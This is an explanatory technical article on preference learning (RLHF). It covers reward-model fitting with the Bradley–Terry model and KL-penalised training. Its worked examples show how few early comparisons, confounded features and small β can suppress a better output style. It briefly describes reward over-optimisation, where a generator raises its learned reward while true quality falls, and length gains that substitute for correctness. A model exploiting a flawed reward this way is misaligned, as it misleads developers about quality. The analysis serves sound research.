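# Exploration in preference learning: how a reward model fitted to few early comparisons can bias later outputs

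## How comparisons train a reward model and a generator

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a formula for a good result. Few people could define a good summary, for example, but most can read two and pick the better one. When the system is a language model, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the method with simulated robots and Atari games, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text.

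The method uses two models because people judge outputs too slowly to score everything needed for training. The generator, the model that produces the outputs, improves only after a very large number of them have been scored. Ziegler and colleagues trained each generator on 2 million outputs, yet 5,000 human judgements were enough for good results on their simplest tasks, which involved continuing a passage from a book in a given style. A second model, the reward model, learned from those judgements to give any output a numerical score, and the generator trained on the scores. That makes 400 scored outputs for every human judgement, so an error in the reward model affects the generator's training many times over.

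### One round of the loop

1. The developers draw a prompt from a collection, say a request to summarise a forum post.
2. The generator writes two outputs for that prompt. They differ because it samples its words at random.
3. A rater reads both and picks the better one. This single judgement is a comparison.
4. Once enough comparisons have come in, the developers fit the reward model to them, so that preferred outputs tend to score higher than rejected ones.
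5. The generator writes new outputs for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.
6. The retrained generator writes the outputs for the next comparisons, and a new round begins.

Papers usually call the generator the policy. Methods of collecting comparisons vary a good deal. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four outputs at a time, since much of a rater's work is reading the prompt. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had raters converse with the model and choose between two replies at every turn.

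In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers chose the best of four outputs, for sentiment and for summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Any account of how raters choose therefore has to allow the same pair of outputs to get different answers on different occasions.

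### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard account is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y to another output y′ for the same prompt depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With no gap, the rater is equally likely to pick either output. A gap of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance of being picked, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

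Nobody observes r. The developers have only a list of comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, and they adjust the reward model until it makes those choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise a loss:

loss(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model scores one output 2 points above the other. If the rater agrees, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss before averaging. If the rater picks the other output, it adds 2.13. The resulting push on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make, which is 0.12 if the rater agrees and 0.88 if the rater disagrees. So the model learns little from a comparison whose result it already predicts with confidence. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this procedure as logistic regression on reward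 differences. The rewards come from a very large network, normally a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 101. Adding 100 to the reward of every output for one prompt, and nothing for another, would also leave the predictions unchanged, since raters only compare outputs for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this ambiguity is harmless for training, because two reward functions that differ by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same best generator. Developers can therefore choose where to put zero, and Christiano and Ziegler, with their colleagues, both shift the scores so that they average zero.

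In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two outputs' rewards determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scored one. Doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises that probability from 73% to 88%, so *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts it too strongly when it describes the reward as "scale-free". With enough comparisons of the same pair, the proportion of raters preferring each output would give a precise estimate of the gap, but three or four comparisons can hardly do so.

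A high score also doesn't mean an answer is good. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown. If both answers to an arithmetic problem are wrong, the rater still picks one, and fitting the reward model still raises that answer's score above the other's.

Because the Bradley–Terry model gives each output one score, its most likely choices can never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* holds that real preferences violate this assumption, and also the assumption that only reward differences matter. The model also implies that mistakes become extremely rare as the reward gap grows, whereas real raters make them at a fairly constant rate, even on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.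 Even if raters fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, a reward model can still go badly wrong because the first comparisons were few.

### What the generator is trained to do

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the generator produces output y when given prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model, which is usually the generator as it was before preference training. The standard objective is to choose π so as to maximise

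E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the generator's answers over sampled prompts. Here r is the learned reward, and the raters' true preferences affect the objective only through it.

The second term penalizes the generator for departing from the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the generator's own outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. If the generator has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write an output, the penalty for that output is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. With β = 0.1, this is 0.23 points of reward, so a modest advantage in score can outweigh the penalty for a large change in behaviour. With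 β = 2, the penalty for the same change is 4.6 points.

Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the generator's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, where raters judged only style, the researchers also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. Staying within the reward model's valid range matters most for early errors, but the penalty protects against them only indirectly. It measures distance from the reference model and ignores how many comparisons support a score, so it doesn't treat a common kind of output differently when raters happen never to have compared it.

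Text consists of discrete words, so developers cannot differentiate this objective through the sampling step and normally use reinforcement learning instead. The generator writes an output and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then subtracts the penalty from the score and uses the result to raise or lower the probability of that output. The objective also has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to train a generator on comparisons without a separate reward model.

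### Who writes the outputs that raters compare

The description so far does not specify how often the loop repeats. In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) distinguish three arrangements that differ in which generator writes the compared outputs and when the models are updated.

| Collection | Who writes the compared outputs | When the models change |
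| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | The initial generator writes all of them | Once, after the last comparison |
| Periodic | The generator from the previous round | After each large block of comparisons |
| Online | The current generator | After every small batch |

In the experiments, which used simulated raters, a periodic block held 25,600 comparisons and an online batch held 64. After each block, the periodic version refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and retrains the generator from its initial state. Shorter blocks give better results but require complete training runs more often, and the computation soon becomes prohibitive. The online version avoids this by adjusting both models a little after each batch.

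Other papers use "online" more loosely. Ziegler and colleagues used the term for a process in which they fitted the reward model once before generator training and 19 more times during it. In their "iterated online" training, Bai and colleagues updated both models about once a week and then had raters judge the new generators' outputs. By the stricter definitions, both methods are closer to periodic collection. Buying data also favors periodic collection because, according to Lambert, commercial suppliers deliver comparisons in weekly batches.

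Researchers collect more comparisons during training because the generator's outputs change. A reward model trained only on the initial generator's outputs may be inaccurate on later ones, even if it scores the early ones well. Researchers still tend to collect comparisons most heavily near the start. Under the schedule that Ziegler and colleagues used, three quarters of the comparisons due after the initial set had arrived by the halfway point of training. Christiano and colleagues requested comparisons at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, a compromise between having a decent reward model early and keeping some comparisons for behaviour that appears late.

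### Exploration and exploitation

A commuter has two routes to a new job. The river road normally takes 25 minutes, but on her first morning a lorry has broken down there and the trip takes 50. The next day she tries the motorway, which takes 35 minutes. She has used it ever since and can now predict her arrival to within a couple of minutes. Each morning she makes the best choice given her evidence, but she can't discover that the evidence was bad by continuing to take the motorway.

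Every system that learns from the results of its own choices must trade off exploitation, which is using the option that looks best, against exploration, which is trying another option because little is known about it. Exploration may give a worse result now but better ones later. A commuter who tries a new route finds out directly how long the trip took. In preference learning, the generator receives only the reward model's score for its output, and that score becomes more accurate only when raters compare outputs of the relevant kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a novel dilemma, in which the system can try behaviour that may be bad but would help it learn the reward, or choose behaviour that it currently rates as good.

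The generator being trained also determines which outputs the raters see. In active learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing which examples people should label, the examples usually come from an existing stock. Here the generator produces them, and every round of training changes what it produces. Developers often want this change. Bai and colleagues had raters compare outputs from newer generators so that they would have better outputs to compare and more data at the upper end of the quality range. But raters no longer see the outputs that the generator has stopped producing, including those that training removed by mistake.

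Developers usually make no deliberate attempt to explore. They train the generator on the current best estimate of the reward, with no adjustment for uncertainty, and draw the next pairs from it. This is called greedy sampling. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) observes that its only source of variety is the generator's own randomness. Some randomness is necessary, since a generator that always picked its most probable next word would give the rater two identical texts. Asghari and colleagues therefore sample from the five most probable words at each step when collecting comparisons, though they test their generators by always picking the most probable word. It is much less clear whether such randomness is enough to bring back a kind of output that the reward model has wrongly scored too low.

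In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes before the generator began to learn from it. They did this to reduce the risk that the generator would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model. A reward model trained on a few comparisons is better than an untrained one, but it can still be wrong about a whole kind of output, and the generator will learn from that error before the next comparisons arrive.

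## What a reward model can learn from a few comparisons

A small example shows how such an error arises. Before preference training, a generator answers questions in four styles, A, B, C and D, equally often. Raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, and A to C at the same rate. They prefer D to A 60% of the time, so D is the best style.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a style that wins with probability p has a reward ln(p/(1 − p)) higher than its opponent's. So A is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above B and C, and D is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 above A. The developers, who don't know these differences, collect 12 comparisons, four of A against each of the other styles. A wins three of the four against each style. In the table, A's reward is set to zero.

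| Style | Share of initial outputs | True reward | Wins against A | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25% | 0 | – | 0 |
| B | 25% | −1.10 | 1 of 4 | −1.10 |
| C | 25% | −1.10 | 1 of 4 | −1.10 |
| D | 25% | +0.41 | 1 of 4 | −1.10 |

The best-fitting rewards reproduce the observed win rates exactly, so they put A ln 3 above every other style. That gap is correct for B and C, but it leaves D's reward 1.50 too low. The fitted reward model predicts that D will beat A 25% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. It also scores D and B the same, though raters would pick D over B 82% of the time. A generator trained on these scores will use D less often.

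### Chance error

Nobody made a mistake in collecting these comparisons. A wins any one comparison against D with probability 0.4, so it wins exactly three out of four with probability 4 × 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.1536 and all four with probability 0.4⁴ = 0.0256. The worse style, A, would therefore come out clearly ahead in 17.9% of batches of four. In another 34.6%, each style wins twice and the fit scores them equally. D comes out ahead in the remaining 47.5%.

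More comparisons help, but slowly. With twenty comparisons between A and D, A would still come out ahead about 13% of the time, and with a hundred, about 2%. After three wins and one loss, the standard error of the fitted gap is √(1/3 + 1) ≈ 1.15, which is larger than the gap. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

The risk also grows with the number of styles. If ten styles each beat A 60% of the time, and raters compare each with A four times, there is an 86% chance that at least one style loses three or more of its four comparisons. A developer who tests many kinds of output with only a few comparisons each should expect to misjudge some of them, and won't know which.

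*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many judgements of the same pair are needed to estimate a win probability to within 10 percentage points. If the true probability is 0.6, it takes 93 judgements at 95% confidence and 32 at 75% confidence. Ten points is about the precision needed here, because D's true win rate is 10 points from 50%. Open datasets usually contain each pair of outputs only once.

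A large dataset can partly make up for chance error, because a reward model pools comparisons from different prompts. If raters compare D-style and A-style answers to a thousand different questions, the errors average out, as long as the network treats the D-style answers as one kind. Chance error then matters mainly for kinds of output that appear in only a few comparisons, which even a very large dataset can contain.

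To get cleaner training data, Lin and colleagues fit a first reward model to all the comparisons, use it to compute the reward gap between the two responses in each pair, and discard the pairs with small gaps. To check whether judgments are more consistent when the gap is larger, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It gave the same verdict every time on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained on the filtered data predicted preferences better, despite having fewer comparisons.

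The filter depends on the first reward model being roughly right. In the running example, suppose a later batch contained comparisons between D and B. The fitted gap between them is zero, so the filter would discard those comparisons, even though D would win 82% of them and they would be good evidence that D's score is too low.

### When one side wins every comparison

If A had won all four comparisons with D, there would have been no best-fitting gap. The loss for a comparison that A wins keeps falling as the gap grows, to 0.007 at 5 points and 0.00005 at 10, and without a defeat for A, no other term in the formula limits the gap. Such one-sided results are common in small batches. With the true win rates of the running example, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the three sets of four comparisons has the same winner all four times.

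*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which a single comparison can badly distort a reward model. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Option 3 wins that single comparison with probability 0.27, and if it does, its fitted reward goes to infinity. A generator that maximised the fitted reward without a KL penalty would then produce only option 3.

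A bigger dataset doesn't help if the extra comparisons leave out the options that have few. For any total above 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with three options, one of which gets one comparison on average, however many the others get. With probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's loss on the true distribution of comparisons is arbitrarily far above the best possible. The fitted rewards do converge to the true ones if every pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as the total grows.

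In practice the scores stay finite because training stops. Developers commonly pass over the comparisons only once, since further passes can raise the loss on held-out data. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified version with a single gradient step from equal rewards, after which each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 would have about 460 more wins than losses from its thousand comparisons with option 2, while option 3 could have at most one more win than losses. Stopping early protects against a freak result, but it leaves the fitted gaps far from their true values and favours options that raters have compared often.

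Their own remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. At the start, each comparison has a label of 1 for the output that the rater picked. The developers make one pass over the data to update the reward model, and then move every label part of the way toward the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − s) × old label + s × predicted probability

Their language-model experiments use s = 0.7. If the model gives the chosen output a 55% chance of winning after the first pass, that output's label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.685. The next pass fits the model to 0.685, which a finite reward gap can match.

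When a pair has many comparisons, the reward model reaches roughly the right gap between the two scores before the labels change much. When a pair has few, the labels drift toward one half before the gap can grow, so the scores stay close together. Zhu and colleagues describe the process with two differential equations whose only resting point has a gap of zero and labels of one half. Even a well-measured gap would therefore disappear if training ran long enough, so the method also needs a stopping point. The paper's accuracy guarantee assumes that the labels barely move during training, which is hard to reconcile with s = 0.7.

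The method still did better in experiments. In simulations with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options, the ordinary fit got worse with repeated passes over the data, while the smoothed fit improved until it converged. These were single runs of a problem designed to be hard. In a larger test, a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters learned from them. Under the ordinary fit, the generator over-optimised within a few thousand steps, with its learned reward rising while the reward from the 6-billion-parameter model fell. With smoothing, the reward from the 6-billion-parameter model kept rising.

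Smoothing would help D little. Each pair in the running example has four comparisons, so smoothing would shrink all three gaps by about the same amount and still leave D below A. It limits how much a few judgements can move a score, but it cannot detect that those judgements were unlucky.

### Features that change together

Chance errors shrink as raters compare the same kinds of output more often, but some other errors do not. Suppose every early pair sets a long correct answer against a short wrong one, and raters pick the long correct one three times in four. They may like length, correctness or both, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which. This is called confounding.

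Each answer has a length feature, which is 1 if it is long and 0 if it is short, and a correctness feature, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its reward is θ₁ × length + θ₂ × correctness. The two answers in each pair differ by 1 in both features, so their rewards differ by θ₁ + θ₂. Fitting the model to the comparisons gives a sum of about 1.10, and all the rows below fit the comparisons equally well.

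| θ₁ (length) | θ₂ (correctness) | Long correct minus short wrong | Short correct minus long wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 |

Ordinary gradient training starting from zero increases both weights by the same amount, so it produces the weights in the middle row. That reward model scores a long wrong answer as highly as a short correct one. Even if raters care only about correctness, the generator can gain as much reward by writing more as by getting the answer right.

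The general condition appears in an earlier paper, where Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Write x for the difference between the two outputs' features in a comparison, and Σ for the average of xxᵀ over all the comparisons. Σ is a square table that records how much the compared outputs differed in each feature and which features differed together. Now take a new pair whose features differ by v. With probability at least 1 − δ,

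error in the predicted gap ≤ √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹v) × C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

Here d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons, B a limit on the size of the weights, λ a small positive number and C a constant. The factor γ shrinks as the possible reward gaps grow, because predictable choices give the model little information.

The first square root measures coverage, or how well the compared outputs represent the ones whose rewards matter. It is larger when raters have less often compared outputs that differ in the same way as the new pair. In the length example, suppose 90 of 100 comparisons were between a long, correct output and a short, wrong one, and the other 10 were between a short, correct output and a long, wrong one. If λ is negligible, the coverage term is about 1.05 for the common kind of pair and 3.16 for the rare kind, so the possible error is three times as large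 for the rare kind. If only one comparison in 100 is of the rare kind, the possible error for that kind is about ten times as large as for the common kind.

Without such a comparison, the error might not shrink at all. Zhu and colleagues suggest making λ proportional to 1/n. The second square root then falls as 1/√n, but the coverage term rises as √n for a difference that never occurred in the data. These changes cancel, so the bound stays the same however many comparisons the developers collect.

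A feature that all the outputs share is harmless, since it cannot change the difference in reward between any two of them. If every answer is polite, the comparisons give no information about how much raters value politeness, but the reward model doesn't need that information to rank those answers. It would need it if training led the generator to write rude answers.

A generator that simply follows the fitted scores can do badly even when the comparisons cover the best output well. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible outputs in which such a generator loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, for any number of comparisons above one. A pessimistic version subtracts more from the scores of poorly covered outputs, and its loss on the same problem falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Pessimism makes sense when no more comparisons will be collected, but in a repeated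 loop, marking down rarely compared outputs also makes them less likely to appear in the next batch.

The theorem assumes fixed features, but a real reward model adjusts its features during training. The bound is therefore a guide to what can go wrong, but developers can't calculate a large model's error directly from it.

### How quality grows with the number of comparisons

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always in favour of the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted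 the labels hardly better than chance. Beyond that point, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Training a reward model for four passes over a dataset gave the same true reward as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially higher one. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger models didn't get past the 2,000-comparison mark much earlier. They warn that this finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be specific to their set-up.

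Newer measurements show no such threshold. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each test prompt, they drew up to 8,192 answers, kept the one with the highest learned reward, and looked up its true reward. For each dataset, they recorded the best true result they got with any number of answers.

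That peak rose linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. On the fitted curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,300 raises the peak as much as going from 10,300 to 300,000. The plain logarithm fits the smallest model almost as well (99.0%), and no test there distinguishes between the two. On either curve, each early comparison raises the peak far more than each later one.

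The square root of a logarithm comes from an argument about selection. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. If the outputs' rewards are independent, the comparisons give no reason to prefer an output outside those 2M, so the largest possible gain is the expected advantage of the best of them. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, that advantage is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)), which is about 2.5σ for 12 comparisons and about 5.2σ for 300,000. A similar bound of σ√(2K) applies to a generator whose KL divergence from the reference model is K. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a generator that departs further from the reference model risks over-optimising.

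About a third of the labels changed when the researchers sampled them from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always favouring the better output, but the same curve still explained around 95% of the variation. However, every label came from a model, so the experiments leave out inconsistent raters and raters who disagree with one another. Choosing the best number of answers also required the true reward, which developers don't have.

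Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Part of the benefit of larger datasets may therefore have come from the wider range of prompts. The results are also averages over 128 test prompts, so a reward model could do well on them and still be wrong about one kind of answer, as the fit in the running example is right about B and C but wrong about D.

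### Choosing the first batch

Developers decide which outputs to compare, even though they can't control how lucky the first comparisons are. If they pair the four styles at random, a quarter of the pairs will contain two answers in the same style, and only one pair in eight will set A against D. Random pairing can also miss a rare style entirely. A style that makes up 2% of the outputs will be missing from 12 random pairs 62% of the time, and from 100 random pairs about 2% of the time. To make sure a small batch includes a rare style, developers have to add it deliberately.

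It also matters which styles raters compare. Zhu and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the comparisons determine every gap if they link all the styles, directly or through other styles. B and D then need no direct comparison, since their gap follows from the gaps between each of them and A, but the uncertainties in those two gaps add up. The table gives the standard error of two gaps for different ways of allocating 12 comparisons, assuming for simplicity that the styles are close enough in quality for every comparison to carry the same information.

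| Layout of 12 comparisons | Gap between A and D | Gap between B and D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A with each other style, 4 times each | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| All six pairs, twice each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A with B, B with C, C with D, 4 times each | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| A with B and C with D, 6 times each | No estimate | No estimate |

Comparing all six pairs estimates the difference between A and D as precisely as the layout in the running example does, and the difference between B and D more precisely. With hundreds of styles, there are too many pairs to compare them all, but a batch of comparisons that links the styles through several short routes is much better than one long chain.

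*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to text. Its network links answers through comparisons and through similarities that the reward model learned in its earlier training on text. The uncertainty about how two answers compare depends on the paths between them. To create more useful links, the generator writes a tree of answers. It completes the prompt once, goes back to a point partway through, writes a different continuation, and repeats this until the tree is full. Raters then compare pairs of complete answers from the tree.

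When answers are generated as a tree, many share an opening, so a judgement about one also gives information about others with the same opening. In theory, the tree reduces uncertainty by a factor of up to order log n/log log n for n comparisons, which grows very slowly. Across three language tasks, the resulting systems won 65% of contests against the baselines on average. Shared openings should also reduce confounding, because answers that differ only in their endings differ in fewer ways. However, all the branches come from the same generator, so the tree cannot include a style that the generator never produces.

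The coverage term suggests a more direct rule, which Zhu and colleagues' 2023 paper describes. At each step, developers choose the pair whose difference in features the existing comparisons cover worst. After a run of comparisons between long correct answers and short wrong ones, the rule would pick a short correct answer and a long wrong one, to separate the effect of length from that of correctness. Because the coverage term depends on the pairs and not on the raters' answers, developers with known features could plan a whole batch in advance. Large reward models have no fixed list of features, so methods for them estimate uncertainty in other ways, such as from disagreement among several reward models.

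All of these methods need varied outputs to choose from. The outputs of a simulated robot that starts with random movements vary little, and early raters may see little except twitching and falling over. *PEBBLE* (2021) has the robot explore without raters before the first query, rewarding it for reaching situations unlike those it has already been in. Raters then compare clips from a wider range of behaviour. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise explain that the extra stage is needed because the first queries vary little when the generator starts out random.

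*PEBBLE* tested the parts of its method on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 queries. Rescoring all stored experience whenever the reward model changed improved performance significantly, because the generator no longer learned from scores assigned by an earlier reward model. Adding the exploration stage made learning faster and raised the final performance further. The paper attributes this gain to the raters seeing more diverse behaviour.

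Varied queries did not make the method robust to noisy answers. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a later benchmark with simulated raters. Both *PEBBLE* and the original method of Christiano and colleagues performed well in it only when the raters made no errors, and their performance dropped significantly once the answers became more random.

A language model doesn't start from random behaviour, so the benefit of exploring before the first query may not carry over directly. Its first answers are already fluent but may be too similar. Developers can widen the range by using more varied prompts or by drawing the first answers from several existing models.

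## How the learned reward narrows what the generator produces

The weight of the KL penalty, β, affects how much an error in the learned reward changes the generator's outputs. When β is small, a modest error can make a whole style nearly disappear.

### The exponential reweighting formula

Suppose training finds the best possible generator for the KL-penalised objective. For a given prompt, that generator produces output y with probability

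π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues used.

The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r turns the objective for any generator π into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

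Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best generator. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that this kind of training matches the generator to a target distribution. Each training step moves the generator toward π*, even if the developers stop before it gets there.

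For two outputs, Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

The penalty depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio, so a difference in reward becomes a ratio of probabilities. Each doubling of one output's probability relative to another's requires the same reward gap, β × 0.69. At β = 1, a gap of 1.10 produces about 1.6 doublings, a factor of 3. At β = 0.1, the same gap produces about 16 doublings, a factor of 59,049. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a gap of only 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used setting. The higher-reward output then becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

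### What happens to the four styles

In the running example, the reference model uses each style 25% of the time, and an unlucky first batch has given D the same learned reward as B and C. The table applies the formula to these learned rewards and to the true ones.

| β | A, learned reward | B, C and D each, learned reward | D, true reward | A, true reward | B and C each, true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
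| 1 | 50% | 16.7% | 47% | 32% | 10.5% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 1.2% | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.0017% | 98% | 1.7% | 0.00003% |

The same four unlucky comparisons therefore do mild harm at β = 1 and remove D almost entirely at β = 0.1. The penalty reduces the damage only because it reduces every change, including the justified move away from B and C.

The training would also look successful. At β = 0.1, the average true reward rises from −0.45 to about 0, because the generator has stopped using two bad styles as well as the best one. Raters would prefer the new generator's answers to the old one's 60% of the time. Training on the true reward would raise this to 68%, but the developers have no reason to expect that number.

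D's share never reaches zero, but at β = 0.1 the generator writes only about one D-style answer in 59,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the best generator. The paper concludes that the generator "cannot collapse", which is true only in the sense that no output's probability falls to zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives limits on how much training can change these probabilities. If no score is larger than B in absolute value, training can multiply or divide an output's probability by at most exp(2B/β), which is a factor of about 485 million when B = 1 and β = 0.1.

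Unlike in the example, some real D-style answers would score higher than others, and the style's share of the output would depend on the average of exp(r/β) over its answers. When β is small, a few high-scoring answers account for most of that average, so a style can keep a large share while losing nearly all the variety within it.

### Narrowing with a perfect reward model

In the right-hand half of the table, the reward model is perfect, but the generator still uses one style 98% of the time. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants. Kang distinguishes between learning which response is best and learning the right probability for every response. Learning the best response is enough for a user who wants one correct proof, but a user who wants a range of story ideas, or a fair picture of what people prefer, needs the right probabilities.

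In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) take the second purpose as their standard. They call a generator preference-matching if its output probabilities are proportional to exp(r), so that the ratio between two outputs' probabilities equals the ratio in which raters choose them. They want this only for prompts with no single correct answer. One of their prompts is a request to suggest a drink. If 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea, a preference-matching generator choosing between the two suggests coffee 70% of the time.

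Training with a KL penalty usually misses this target, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 20% of the time and tea 80%. At β = 1, the trained generator suggests coffee with probability

(0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 37%

If the reference model suggests coffee only 1% of the time, the trained model suggests it 2.3% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which one side's preference practically disappears from the outputs. A balanced reference model removes the problem at β = 1 but not at smaller values. At β = 0.1, a model trained from a balanced reference would suggest coffee 99.98% of the time.

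To see how lopsided reference models are, the researchers generated two responses to each prompt in a dataset and compared their probabilities under the reference model. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response was often overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text grows. A lopsided pair therefore does not show that a whole opinion has vanished, because long answers may be common as a group even though any particular one is improbable.

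Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so the generator maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y). By the same algebra as before, the best generator is then proportional to exp(r). In the running example, this would give the shares in the β = 1 row, because the reference model there is balanced. D would keep 16.7% of the outputs even with the mistaken reward.

The simple version failed for text. Most possible sequences of words are meaningless, and without a reference model little stops the generator from producing them. On OPT-1.3B, the generated text had a perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of about 2,344, which indicates gibberish, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

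They tested this version by measuring how far the generator's relative probabilities for pairs of responses were from the reward model's preferences. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. This test treats the reward model's preferences as correct, so the improvement would be just as large if the reward model had misjudged a style. The method corrects the bias that training adds to the learned preferences, but not errors in the preferences themselves.

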